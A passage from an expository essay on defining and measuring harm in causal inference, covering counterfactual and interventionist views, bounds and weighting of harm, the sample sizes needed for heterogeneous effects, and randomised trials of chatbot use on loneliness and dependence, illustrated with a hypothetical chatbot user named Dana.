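Recent work obtains narrower ranges by assuming something about how a person's two outcomes are related. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, use their correlation, ρ. It is positive if people who would do well without the chatbot are also more likely than others to do well with it. In a group with given traits,

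fraction harmed = μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ√(μ₀(1 − μ₀)μ₁(1 − μ₁)).

For the trial participants aged 30 or over, this is about 5.1% − ρ × 8.5%. If ρ can't be negative, the upper limit falls from 6% to 5.1%. Wu and colleagues consider a non-negative ρ a mild assumption in medicine, because a patient's general health affects both outcomes. If an expert also says that ρ is at most 0.3, the range becomes 2.6% to 5.1%. Under those assumptions, the chatbot certainly harms some people in this group, even though the group does better with it on average.

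This gain comes entirely from the expert's judgment. Wu and colleagues prove that knowing ρ is equivalent to knowing the fraction harmed, and trial data can't determine either. An expert who gives a range for ρ is therefore also giving a range for the fraction harmed. The method is mainly useful for showing how much the conclusion depends on that judgment.

Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, make a stronger assumption, called comonotonicity. It requires that anyone who would do better than another person without the treatment would do at least as well as that person with it. They think this is plausible when two options differ only in dose, intensity or method of delivery. For yes-or-no outcomes, it means that the treatment either harms nobody or benefits nobody. The chatbot trial rules this out for the whole population,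 because the chatbot must harm at least 5% of younger people and benefit at least 9% of older ones. The assumption could still hold within each age group. The fraction harmed would then be exactly 5% among younger people and zero among older ones like Dana, but the conclusion that she is safe would depend on the maker's assumption, because the trial alone can't establish it. Kawakami and Tian also derive limits that don't need the assumption, for cases where it is implausible.

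A treatment's total effect can also hide harm. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does through something else it changes. A chatbot might affect Dana directly through their conversations and indirectly by changing how often she sees friends. In one of the paper's examples, the direct effect harms half the population and the indirect effect harms the other half, but nobody is worse off overall because the other effect makes up for the harm. The method gives a range for each kind of harm, but it requires the researcher to have recorded everything that affects both the intermediate step and the outcome. A chatbot's maker would need to know, for instance, who was already withdrawing from friends because of low mood.

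Watson and Beckers drop the usual assumption that each person's two outcomes are fixed in advance, and allow them to depend on chance. This makes weaker assumptions possible, though it doesn't change the ranges by itself. For example, a researcher can assume that a drug never lowers anybody's *chance* of recovery, rather than that it harms nobody. Watson and Beckers apply this to a trial with Mueller and Pearl's recovery rates, 49% with treatment and 21% without, but with different survey data. Harm could be as high as 21% based on the trial alone, and adding the survey lowers the limit to 16%. The assumption about chances lowers it further, to 11.5%. If doctors should treat only when the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm, harm has to be below 14%. They can then decide to treat if they accept the assumption, but not from the data alone. The combined data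 are consistent with the assumption but can't establish it.

Watson and Beckers also assume that nobody's chance of a good outcome is too close to 0 or 1. They tested this assumption on a model built from census data, in which having a degree affects whether someone earns more than $50,000. It narrowed the range for the share of people who would earn that much only if they had a degree, from 16 percentage points to 3. But they had built the model, so they knew how close to 0 and 1 the chances came. They warn that a wrong guess about this can produce a range that misses the true value.

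Allowing for chance also changes what counts as harm. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of staying well this year, with or without the chatbot. In Watson and Beckers's models, the two outcomes are then independent. The probability of harm, meaning that someone would stay well without the chatbot but become depressed with it, is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, even though the chatbot changes nobody's chances. If we assume instead that each person would have the same luck either way, the probability of harm is zero. A trial couldn't distinguish between these assumptions, because 90% of each group would stay well under both.

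## Judging an AI system without individual counterfactuals

Dawid and Senn think that one can decide whether to offer the chatbot without knowing which of these assumptions is right. Their view, called interventionist, is that a decision should compare the expected outcomes of each action for people with the same known characteristics. Let p be the probability that a patient with certain recorded characteristics recovers if her doctor treats her, and q the probability if the doctor doesn't. The doctor should treat her if p is greater than q. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the doctor scores each one and compares the average scores with and without treatment. If the drug is scarce, the patients with the largest p − q should get it first. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries on average.

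This rule ignores what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. Dawid and Senn compare that unseen outcome to any other characteristic the doctor hasn't recorded. She could average over its possible values, but she would just get the recovery rate she started with. Since p − q always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, knowing those two separately wouldn't change her decision.

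No data could check the split either, since nobody ever sees both of a patient's outcomes. Dawid and Senn doubt that the pair of outcomes exists, because it would have to be fixed before the doctor acts, which makes sense only in a fully deterministic world. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) accepts this objection and generalises Pearl's theory of counterfactuals so that it no longer assumes determinism. That removes the philosophical objection, but a trial still measures only the averages.

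Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, turn the view into a definition of harm. A treatment harms a patient, in the interventionist sense, if people who share the patient's relevant characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. They argue that this definition fits medical ethics better than the counterfactual one. When a doctor can't be certain of the result, ethicists usually judge her by whether she took due care. If trials show that two treatments work equally well, she may choose either, even though some of her patients would have done better on the other.

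### The price of weighting harm

Suppose 80 of 100 patients would survive a disease without treatment and 85 would survive with treatment. Suppose also that the treatment saves 15 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. Another 70 survive either way, and 5 die either way.

A doctor who counts each harm three times gives the treatment a score of 15 − 3 × 10 = −15 and withholds it, so five more people die. With a weight of w, the score is 15 − 10w, so she would withhold the treatment whenever she thought killing a patient was more than 1.5 times as bad as failing to save one. If a treatment kills anybody, a high enough weight will rule it out, however many people it saves.

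Dawid and Senn make the same point with Mueller and Pearl's invented drug, which saves 49% of men and kills 21%. If the doctor gives each death the drug causes three times the weight of each life it saves, he withholds the drug, and 21% of men survive instead of 49%. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that when policymakers optimise counterfactual utilities, "in general, more people will die".

Someone who weights harm can reply that she knows this and accepts five more deaths to avoid ten killings, but she can't know that the treatment would kill ten people. If 80% of patients in a trial survive untreated and 85% survive treated, the treatment could kill anywhere from 0 to 15 in 100. If she gives each killing three times the weight of a life saved, she should withhold the treatment if it kills more than 2.5 in 100. Her decision therefore depends on a guess that neither the trial nor her patients'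 later outcomes can test.

### Mueller and Pearl's reply

Mueller and Pearl replied that counterfactual reasoning is vital for good policy, and compared it to the use of imaginary numbers in engineering. In their example, the drug raises survival equally in both sexes but kills some men and no women. They argued that an interventionist would miss this difference.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that the comparison was unfair because Mueller and Pearl used a survey of what people choose for themselves in their counterfactual analysis but not in their interventionist one. With the survey, an interventionist can compare averages separately for men who would choose the drug and men who would avoid it. Every avoider would die with the drug, so it harms the avoiders in the interventionist sense too. If a doctor gave the drug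 only to the choosers, 70 men in 100 would survive (49 choosers and 21 avoiders), compared with 49 if she treated everybody.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two analyses always agree in this way. A trial alone shows that a treatment harms somebody, in the counterfactual sense, only if it also shows that the treatment lowers average survival. When a survey is added, the combined data show such harm if and only if they show that the treatment lowers average survival among the choosers or among the avoiders.

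Like Mueller and Pearl's own calculation, the proof needs a trial and a survey of the same population. Dawid and Senn doubt that this is realistic. They cite an arthritis study that ran in two parts with nearly identical protocols, yet patients taking the same drug had different results in the two parts.

The theorem also covers only how to detect harm, not how much weight to give it. In the example with 80 and 85 survivors, neither analysis detects harm from the trial alone, because the treatment might kill nobody. A doctor who gives harm triple weight might still refuse to use the treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud claim only that the two sides will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings, which does not resolve the main disagreement between the two sides.

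### Guns, bail and tuberculosis

Counting harm more heavily than benefit can give absurd results when chance decides who lives. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player who has to spin the cylinder of a gun and fire it at himself. His gun has one bullet in six chambers, and he may swap it for one with one bullet in seven chambers. If the two guns' spins are independent, of every 42 players, 6 would survive only with the seven-chamber gun and 5 only with the six-chamber gun. A rule that counts each death caused by the swap as two gives the swap a score of 6 − 2 × 5 = −4, so the player keeps the deadlier gun.

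Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is to calculate each person's chance of survival under each option before applying the weight. Swapping raises every player's chance from 5/6 to 6/7, so it harms nobody. They contrast this with a choice between two snakebite antidotes. The first fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the second fails in the one-seventh who have a different one. The survival rates are again 5/6 and 6/7, but switching to the second antidote would kill particular people whom the first would have saved. In this case, they think extra weight on harm might be reasonable.

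In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) object that this solution isn't unique. The swap could count as harmful only if it lowers the player's chance of survival, or its harm could be measured by multiplying his chance of surviving with the old gun by his chance of dying with the new one. The two formulas agree whenever each outcome is certain, but the first favours the seven-chamber gun and the second the six-chamber gun.

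Koch and colleagues also answer the charge that weighting harm is incoherent. The standard axioms of rational choice require, among other things, that preferences never run in a circle. A person who weights harm can satisfy all of them if each outcome she ranks includes both what happens and what would have happened under the other options. This is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't show that the weight is wise, since the doctor who lets five more people die is also consistent.

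Their case for the weight itself is a bail example with the same numbers as the gun example. Suppose that 5/6 of defendants avoid a new arrest if a judge releases them without bail, and 6/7 do if the judge demands cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give the second group more weight. But the example is appealing partly because people who can't pay may go to jail, which is bad for them whatever they would have done otherwise. The judge could count time in jail against bail without using any counterfactuals.

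Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, raise a problem that appears only with three or more options. In an invented example, they rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Less fortunate patients | More fortunate patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
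| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. These minimums hold however the outcomes of the three options combine in individual patients. A doctor who changes treatment whenever the change helps at least as many people as it harms could therefore switch from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to nothing.

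Ranking treatments by average score can't produce a circle, but somebody has to choose the score for each outcome. If the outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses.

Koch and colleagues reply that the circle arises because the doctor compares the treatments two at a time, with a new baseline each time. It disappears if the doctor evaluates all three together, although the ranking of two treatments may then depend on the third. Using one default throughout, as Richens and colleagues do, also prevents the circle. So the example is a strong objection to counting winners and losers against a shifting baseline, but a weaker one to counterfactual harm in general.

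### Capping harm

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, cap harm instead of weighting it. They look for the policy with the best average outcome among those that keep harm below the cap even in the worst case the data allow. For yes-or-no outcomes, they give each group a priority score equal to its average gain from moving to its best treatment, divided by the largest share of the group that the move could harm.

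In one of the paper's examples, a group's recovery rate would rise from 15% to 65%. The gain is 50 points and the move could harm at most 15% of the group, so its score is 50/15, or about 3.3. Another group's rate would rise from 55% to 95%, a gain of 40 points with at most 5% harmed, so its score is 40/5, or 8. The second group goes first although it gains less. Policymakers move groups in this order, the "lexical ordering" of the paper's subtitle, until they reach the cap. Each group goes straight to its best treatment without trying an intermediate one, which the paper calls leapfrogging.

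A cap can also lead to more deaths. The treatment with 85 survivors in 100 could kill up to 15. Under a cap of 5 in 100, a doctor could treat only a third of her patients, and about 82 in 100 would survive instead of 85, though she can calculate this difference from the trial. Scauda and colleagues acknowledge that the cap limits total harm but doesn't protect every individual or subgroup. The ranking is also hard to estimate. In simulations based on a breast cancer trial with 987 patients, their method found only about half of the three or six groups with the highest priority.

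Counterfactual harm looks most useful for breaking ties, when avoiding it doesn't lead to more deaths. If Mueller and Pearl's drug were scarce, Scauda and colleagues would give it to women before men, because it raises survival by 28 percentage points in both groups but kills only men. They add the condition that nothing more is known about the patients. That condition matters because if doctors could ask patients what they would choose, the drug should go first to men who want it. It raises those men's survival rate from 0% to 70%, but raises women's by at most 30 points, whatever they would choose.

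*Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (Shahn and Stensrud, 2026) shows that limits on the fraction harmed can also be used to measure how much such information might help. If the treatment kills 10 people in 100, a doctor who recognised those ten and left them untreated would have 95 survivors, compared with 85 if everyone were treated. Real doctors may fall well short of that. Suppose 82 survive when doctors use their own judgment. If no doctor does worse than treating nobody, and doctors' treatment habits are unrelated to the kinds of patients they see, then at most 40% of patients see a doctor whose judgment is at least as good as treating everyone.

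### Injuring and failing to help

Many people think that injuring someone is worse than failing to help her, and an interventionist can partly agree. Sarvet and Stensrud allow the score for an outcome to depend on the action that preceded it, so a death after treatment can count for more than a death without treatment. For example, if 15 of 100 patients in a trial die with treatment and 20 of 100 die without it, a doctor who counts a death after treatment more than 20/15, or about 1.33, times as heavily would withhold the treatment. This rule can lead to more deaths, but every number it needs comes from the trial.

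However, the rule penalises the doctor for all 15 deaths after treatment, including the 5 that would have happened anyway. It also can't distinguish between the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compare, since 20 patients in 100 die after each.

More detailed records could help with that. If one treatment sometimes causes a fatal allergic reaction, doctors can record those deaths separately from deaths due to the disease and give them more weight. They need to know that the treatment causes such reactions, but not whether a particular patient would have lived without it. This approach also counts a patient who dies from the reaction but would have died from the disease a week later, whom the simple counterfactual comparison leaves out. A chatbot's maker could similarly count the conversations that encourage a user to hurt herself. This approach works less well for a depression that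 develops over months and looks like any other.

Only a cross-world comparison can put extra weight on people who would otherwise have been fine. Koch and colleagues explain that a trial can determine the average value of a counterfactual score only if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. When there are just two options, any such score leads to the same choice as some score without counterfactuals. So in a choice between the chatbot and no chatbot, a trial can't determine the average value of any score that can't be replaced by one without counterfactuals.

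### What "the chatbot harms Dana" means

To an interventionist, "the chatbot harms Dana" means that people who share her relevant characteristics do worse on average with the chatbot than with a stated alternative, such as no chatbot. In the earlier trial, people aged 30 or over, like Dana, did better on average with the chatbot than without it, so if the trial records only age, the chatbot doesn't harm her. But those in this group who lived alone, as she does, did worse with it, so if the trial also records whether people live alone, the chatbot does harm her. Sarvet and Stensrud would use the largest set of measured characteristics for which the direction of the effect is known. This rule gives a definite answer, but a maker that measures fewer characteristics may find less harm.

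Whether the chatbot harmed Dana in this sense depends on the best available data about people like her, not on how her own year turns out. If those data show that such people do better with the chatbot, then it didn't harm her, even if she becomes depressed and would have stayed well without it.

An interventionist also can't distinguish a chatbot that affects nobody from one that harms some users and protects equally many others, if no recorded trait separates the two groups. If researchers found such a trait, the interventionist could say that the chatbot harms one group and protects the other, and advise the harmed group to stop using it.

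## How finely the effects of a treatment or an AI system can be learned

Researchers have to estimate conditional average effects to find a trait that separates the users a chatbot harms from the users it protects. They need the same estimates to decide whether the chatbot harms Dana under the interventionist view, and to set limits on the fraction of people like her who are harmed under the counterfactual view. But a trial big enough to measure the average effect is usually far too small to show how the effect varies between groups.

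### Separate models and causal forests

The simplest method fits separate outcome models to the treated and untreated groups. In a randomised chatbot trial, it works like this.

1. Take the participants who had the chatbot, and fit a model that predicts the chance of depression from recorded traits.
2. Fit another model to the participants who didn't have it.
3. Enter Dana's traits into both models.
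4. Subtract one prediction from the other.

If the models give 7% with the chatbot and 10% without it, the estimated effect is a 3-point drop in risk. But each model is built to predict depression, not the difference the chatbot makes, and their errors can add up. If the 7% is two points too low and the 10% is two points too high, the true figures are 9% with the chatbot and 8% without it, and the chatbot raises the risk for people like Dana.

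A causal forest searches directly for differences in the effect. It consists of many decision trees, which sort people into groups using yes-or-no questions about them.

1. Draw a random sample of the trial's participants and divide it in half.
2. Use one half to choose the questions. At each step, pick the question that makes the chatbot's estimated effect differ most between the resulting groups.
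3. Use the other half to estimate the effect in each final group, by comparing members who had the chatbot with members who didn't.
4. Repeat this with many random samples, and average the estimates for people with Dana's traits across all the trees.

Statisticians call this division in half "honesty". With many possible questions, some will seem to separate large effects from small ones by chance, and they are unlikely to do so again with fresh participants. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) used causal forests in a randomised evaluation of help for about 23,500 unemployed people. As a similar precaution, when a forest's data included the person whose effect was being estimated, the researchers used only the trees built without that person.

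Both methods produce a number for any combination of traits, including combinations that few participants have.

### Sixteen times the sample

The difference between a treatment's effects in two groups is called an interaction. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman works out how much harder it is to estimate than an average effect. Suppose that N people take part in a trial, half of them get the chatbot, and half of each arm live alone. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much it varies between people. The average effect is a difference between two averages, each over N/2 people, so its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

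√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction compares the effect on people who live alone with the effect on everyone else. It involves four averages, each over N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction equally well takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

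A trial of 1,000 people that scores wellbeing on a scale can estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.063 standard deviations. It has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.18 standard deviations. If the effect differs by half that amount between people who live alone and people who don't, the same trial has only a 10% chance of detecting the difference, and researchers would need 16,000 participants for an 80% chance. A significant estimate from the smaller trial would also overstate the difference, because it would have to exceed about 0.25 when the true difference is 0.09. Gelman calculates that significant estimates average more than three times the true value.

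The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. Several readers asked Gelman what justifies this assumption, and he answered that it is a starting point that people should change to fit their application. In a 2023 post with the same title, he gives the example of two equal groups with effects of 15 and 25, which average 20 and differ by 10, giving the factor of 16. His other examples are effects of 10 and 30, which give a factor of 4, and effects of 0 and 40, which give a factor of 1. If a chatbot harmed people who live alone and protected everyone else to the same degree, the average effect would be zero and the interaction would be easier to detect than the average, provided the researchers had thought to record who lives alone.

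Unequal groups make the problem worse. If only a tenth of participants live alone, the factor rises from 16 to about 44.

Yes-or-no outcomes such as depression also usually need larger trials. If 90% of people stay well without the chatbot and 92% with it, a trial needs about 6,400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point gain. To have the same chance of detecting a one-point difference between the gains in two equally sized groups, it needs about 103,000. In the earlier example, people aged 30 or over who lived alone did 5 points worse with the chatbot. A trial of 1,000 might include 50 such people, 25 in each arm. The standard error of the effect on them would be about 12 points, so the chatbot would have roughly a one-in-three chance of appearing to help them.

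### Aspirin after a stroke

Even trials with about 20,000 participants may not be enough to estimate personalised treatment effects. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) tested 17 methods, including separate outcome models and causal forests, on data from two trials of aspirin for stroke patients. The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients, who received either 300 mg of aspirin a day for two weeks or no aspirin. The Chinese Acute Stroke Trial enrolled 21,106, who received either 160 mg a day for four weeks or a placebo. Both trials recorded 16 characteristics before treatment, including age, blood pressure and level of consciousness.

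The researchers fitted each method to a random two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the other third. The main outcome was death or dependency, measured at six months in the international trial. Nobody can compare an estimate with one patient's true effect, so the researchers sorted patients by their estimated effects and compared the outcomes of those who had received aspirin with those of patients who hadn't.

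The estimates suggested that aspirin helped some patients and harmed others. In the training data, patients predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse with it, and patients predicted to benefit did better. This pattern disappeared in the test data from the same trial. It also disappeared when the researchers repeated the random split up to 1,000 times, split the international trial by geography, merged the two trials, or trained the models on one trial and tested them on the other.

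The table shows results for four of the methods in the international trial. The ranking score measures how well a method identifies which patients benefit more, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The fit score compares the method's estimates with using a single estimate for every patient. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below zero means the single estimate would have been better.

| Method | Ranking, training | Ranking, test | Fit, training | Fit, test |
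|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random forests | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −5.86 |
| Separate logistic regressions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| Causal forest | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| X-learner with Bayesian trees | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Of the 16 methods with a fit score, 14 scored below zero on the test data. The X-learner, which predicts each patient's missing outcome and then models the differences between observed and predicted outcomes, is an exception in the table, although one method in 17 could do well by luck. Chen and colleagues wanted scores close to 1, which is too strict for the ranking score because chance affects which patients recover. If the effects were small, even someone who knew every conditional average effect exactly would score only slightly above 0.5.

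A doctor who relied on the usual checks would have missed the failure. Most of the methods produced a similar spread of estimated effects in the training and test data, and even simple models were good at predicting who would die or become dependent, but neither check shows whether the estimated *effects* are right.

But the study doesn't establish whether aspirin's effect varies among stroke patients. If aspirin had the same effect on everyone, the methods would still have found patterns in the training data by luck and lost them in the test data. The effect might instead vary with something the trials didn't record, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge, or with the recorded traits but by too little to detect. A third of the international trial is about 6,000 patients with complete records. By Gelman's formula, aspirin's effects on two halves of them would have to differ by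 about 7 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the split 1,000 times averages out the luck of any one split but doesn't add patients.

Chen and colleagues simulated patients whose treatment effects really did vary, then tested whether different methods could recover that variation. With 20,000 patients, logistic regression succeeded when the true relationships had the form it assumed, but causal forests and separate random forests did badly on the same data. All the methods failed when the researchers gave them only characteristics almost unrelated to the effect. A failed test can therefore mean that the effects didn't vary, that the method was wrong for the data, or that important traits were missing.

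### Estimates that held up

Some estimates of how effects vary between people have held up when tested. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) used causal forests to study a randomised change to the way borrowers repay pawn loans. A formal test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the effect was the same for everyone. The estimated effects varied a lot between borrowers but were overwhelmingly positive, and the paper reports that they were well calibrated. So the methods can work outside simulations when the effect varies enough with traits that researchers have recorded. However, the paper warns that the spread of its estimates is not an estimate of how borrowers' true average effects are distributed.

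Two methods can also give the same person different conditional average effects. In *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024) propose correcting such estimates with Reconcile, which uses disagreements between two models to find a group for which one of them is wrong. They cite a study of three validated scores for heart disease risk, which doctors use to decide who should take aspirin. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

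This example understates the difficulty, because those scores predict heart disease, not the effect of aspirin. Researchers can settle a dispute about risk by following the disputed group and counting who becomes ill. For a dispute about an effect, they need to compare treated and untreated members of the group, preferably assigned at random. That comparison has twice the standard error of a simple frequency, so it needs four times as many people for the same precision. With depression rates like those above, finding out whether a chatbot raises or lowers the rate in a disputed group by one point would take about 6,400 randomised people, all from that group.

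### Randomised trials of chatbots

Trials of AI systems have so far been much smaller than the stroke trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, which made nine conditions of about 109 people each.

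The average differences were small. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, participants who used voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 points compared with freely chosen ones but lowered emotional dependence on the chatbot by 0.06 points, on a scale from 1 to 5. Loneliness also fell slightly in the whole sample, but every participant used a chatbot, so the season could have caused the fall. Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier. They chose how long to talk, so longer use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked for longer.

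Fang and colleagues also found that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely they had been at the start, and that people who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent. Fang and colleagues present these results as exploratory. More importantly, the results describe outcomes rather than effects, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. People who attach easily might have become just as lonely over those four weeks without using one.

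To compare effects between types of user, the study could only test whether some people did better with one version of the chatbot than with another. For instance, people with high initial dependence ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. But Fang and colleagues measured initial dependence after a week of use, when the voice might already have affected it.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned participants to talk to the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks or to do something that didn't involve AI. It set out to test whether lonely people were more susceptible to the chatbot's social effects. By including a group without a chatbot, researchers can at least investigate how a companion chatbot's effect varies between users.

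In a larger trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it friendlier and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday, and another 1,506 people had a single conversation. On average, the relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations compared with the relationship-avoiding ones (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05).

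This interval rules out all but a tiny average difference between the versions, but it doesn't rule out large effects in opposite directions that cancel out across users. It implies a standard error of about 0.025. Comparing the effects on two equal halves of the sample would double the standard error, so the effects in the two halves would have to differ by about 0.14 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detection. The trial would probably not reveal a bad effect on 2% of users unless researchers knew which 2% to look at.

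Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their responses changed over the month. In one group, 23% of the total, people became sadder about ending conversations while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers describe as a sign of developing dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm. It is the reciprocal of an average effect, here a rise of 1/23, or about 4 percentage points. Among 100 people, the relationship-seeking versions might have caused the pattern in 4 and prevented it in none, or caused it in 10 and prevented it in 6. The pattern also describes how people had already responded, so Dana couldn't use it to predict her own response.

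Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked their access to more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also saw more people in person, but its emotional state and general psychological wellbeing didn't improve significantly.

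The benefit was greater for people with older accounts, but it didn't vary with daily time spent on AI. This comes closest to what Dana wants to know, because it compares effects and not just outcomes. But the evidence is weak, because the trial only just detected the average effect (p = 0.028), and the interaction with account age was about as large (p = 0.021). In a trial this size, a smaller true interaction would have looked significant only if chance had exaggerated it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, but early adopters may also differ from later ones. The result may not apply to someone who uses a companion chatbot in the evenings, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most attached users.

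Other trials have found no such differences. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app with 486 students over six weeks. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen more steeply. The effects didn't differ significantly by demographic group or initial mental health after the researchers corrected for testing many differences. But even before that correction, a trial of 486 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the effects on two equal groups only if that difference is at least about half a standard deviation. If students who were already depressed had gained half as much as the others, the trial would probably not have detected it.

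### Repeating the experiment on one person

Dana could avoid the problem of finding people like her by taking part in a single-person trial, also called an n-of-1 trial. A coin flip decides which weeks she uses the chatbot, and she records her mood every week. The difference between her average mood in weeks with the chatbot and weeks without it estimates the chatbot's average effect on her. Doctors use such trials for chronic conditions such as pain, where a drug takes effect and wears off quickly.

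Gelman's formula for the average effect also applies here, with weeks in place of people. If Dana's mood score varies by 10 points from week to week for other reasons, a 20-week trial has a standard error of about 4.5 points. She could reliably detect an effect of 12 or 13 points but would probably miss one of 5. The result would be an average over those weeks, so it might not hold in a month when she has less company.

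The method assumes that one week's treatment doesn't affect the next week's outcome, which is doubtful for chatbots. In Zhao and colleagues' follow-up survey, respondents who had given up AI for two weeks were still less lonely two weeks after they could use it again. If Dana left two weeks between her test weeks to let such effects fade, 20 test weeks would take more than a year, and the chatbot's effect on her might change in that time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Dana would also know which weeks were which, and her expectations could affect her mood.

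Some outcomes rule out such a trial. If Dana loses her job during a week with the chatbot, she can't go back and see whether she would have kept it during a week without it. After a suicide, there are no later weeks to compare. Even an episode of depression is a poor outcome to use, because it can last for months and may make another one more likely.

Dana could instead measure something reversible, such as her mood after each conversation, but that may not predict the harm she cares about. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt better after talking to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones, yet their emotional health was no better after a month. To find out whether feeling better after conversations means fewer episodes of depression, researchers would have to study many people, so Dana would again be relying on evidence from a group.

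### Intervals for one person's effect

Even if researchers can't repeat the experiment on Dana, they can give a range for the treatment's effect on her. This range has to be wider than the range for an average effect, because people with the same recorded traits can respond differently.

The statisticians Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès published a method for calculating such ranges in 2021. Suppose a trial scores wellbeing from 0 to 100. Researchers fit a model to some of the participants who didn't have the chatbot, then check its predictions on the rest of that group. Say that 90% of the actual scores fall within 15 points of the prediction. Because the trial assigned people at random, the same should hold for the scores that people with the chatbot would have had without it. If one of them scored 62, and the model predicts 58 for her without the chatbot, her score without it should lie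 between 43 and 73. The chatbot's effect on her is then between −11 and +19. Across all the people who had the chatbot, about 90% of these ranges will contain the person's true effect.

Dana wasn't in the trial, so both of her scores are unknown and need a range. If each range misses the true score for 5% of people, at most 10% of people have either score outside its range. Suppose the 95% ranges extend 18 points either side of predictions of 60 with the chatbot and 58 without it. The range for the effect on Dana is then −34 to +38. Lei and Candès can narrow the ranges for new people by learning from the participants' traits how wide the participants' ranges need to be, but the ranges still have to cover individual effects, not just their average.

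More participants wouldn't narrow Dana's range much. With an unlimited number, researchers would know that the average effect on people with her record was exactly +2, but those people's scores would still vary for reasons nobody had recorded. The range also has to allow for Dana having an unusually good year with the chatbot and an unusually bad one without it, because the trial can't show how the two outcomes are related.

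Readers can easily mistake a narrower interval for one that describes an individual effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which used causal forests to explore the results of an experiment with an AI writing tool, warns that the shaded bands on its graphs show uncertainty about a smoothed curve, not about individual effects.

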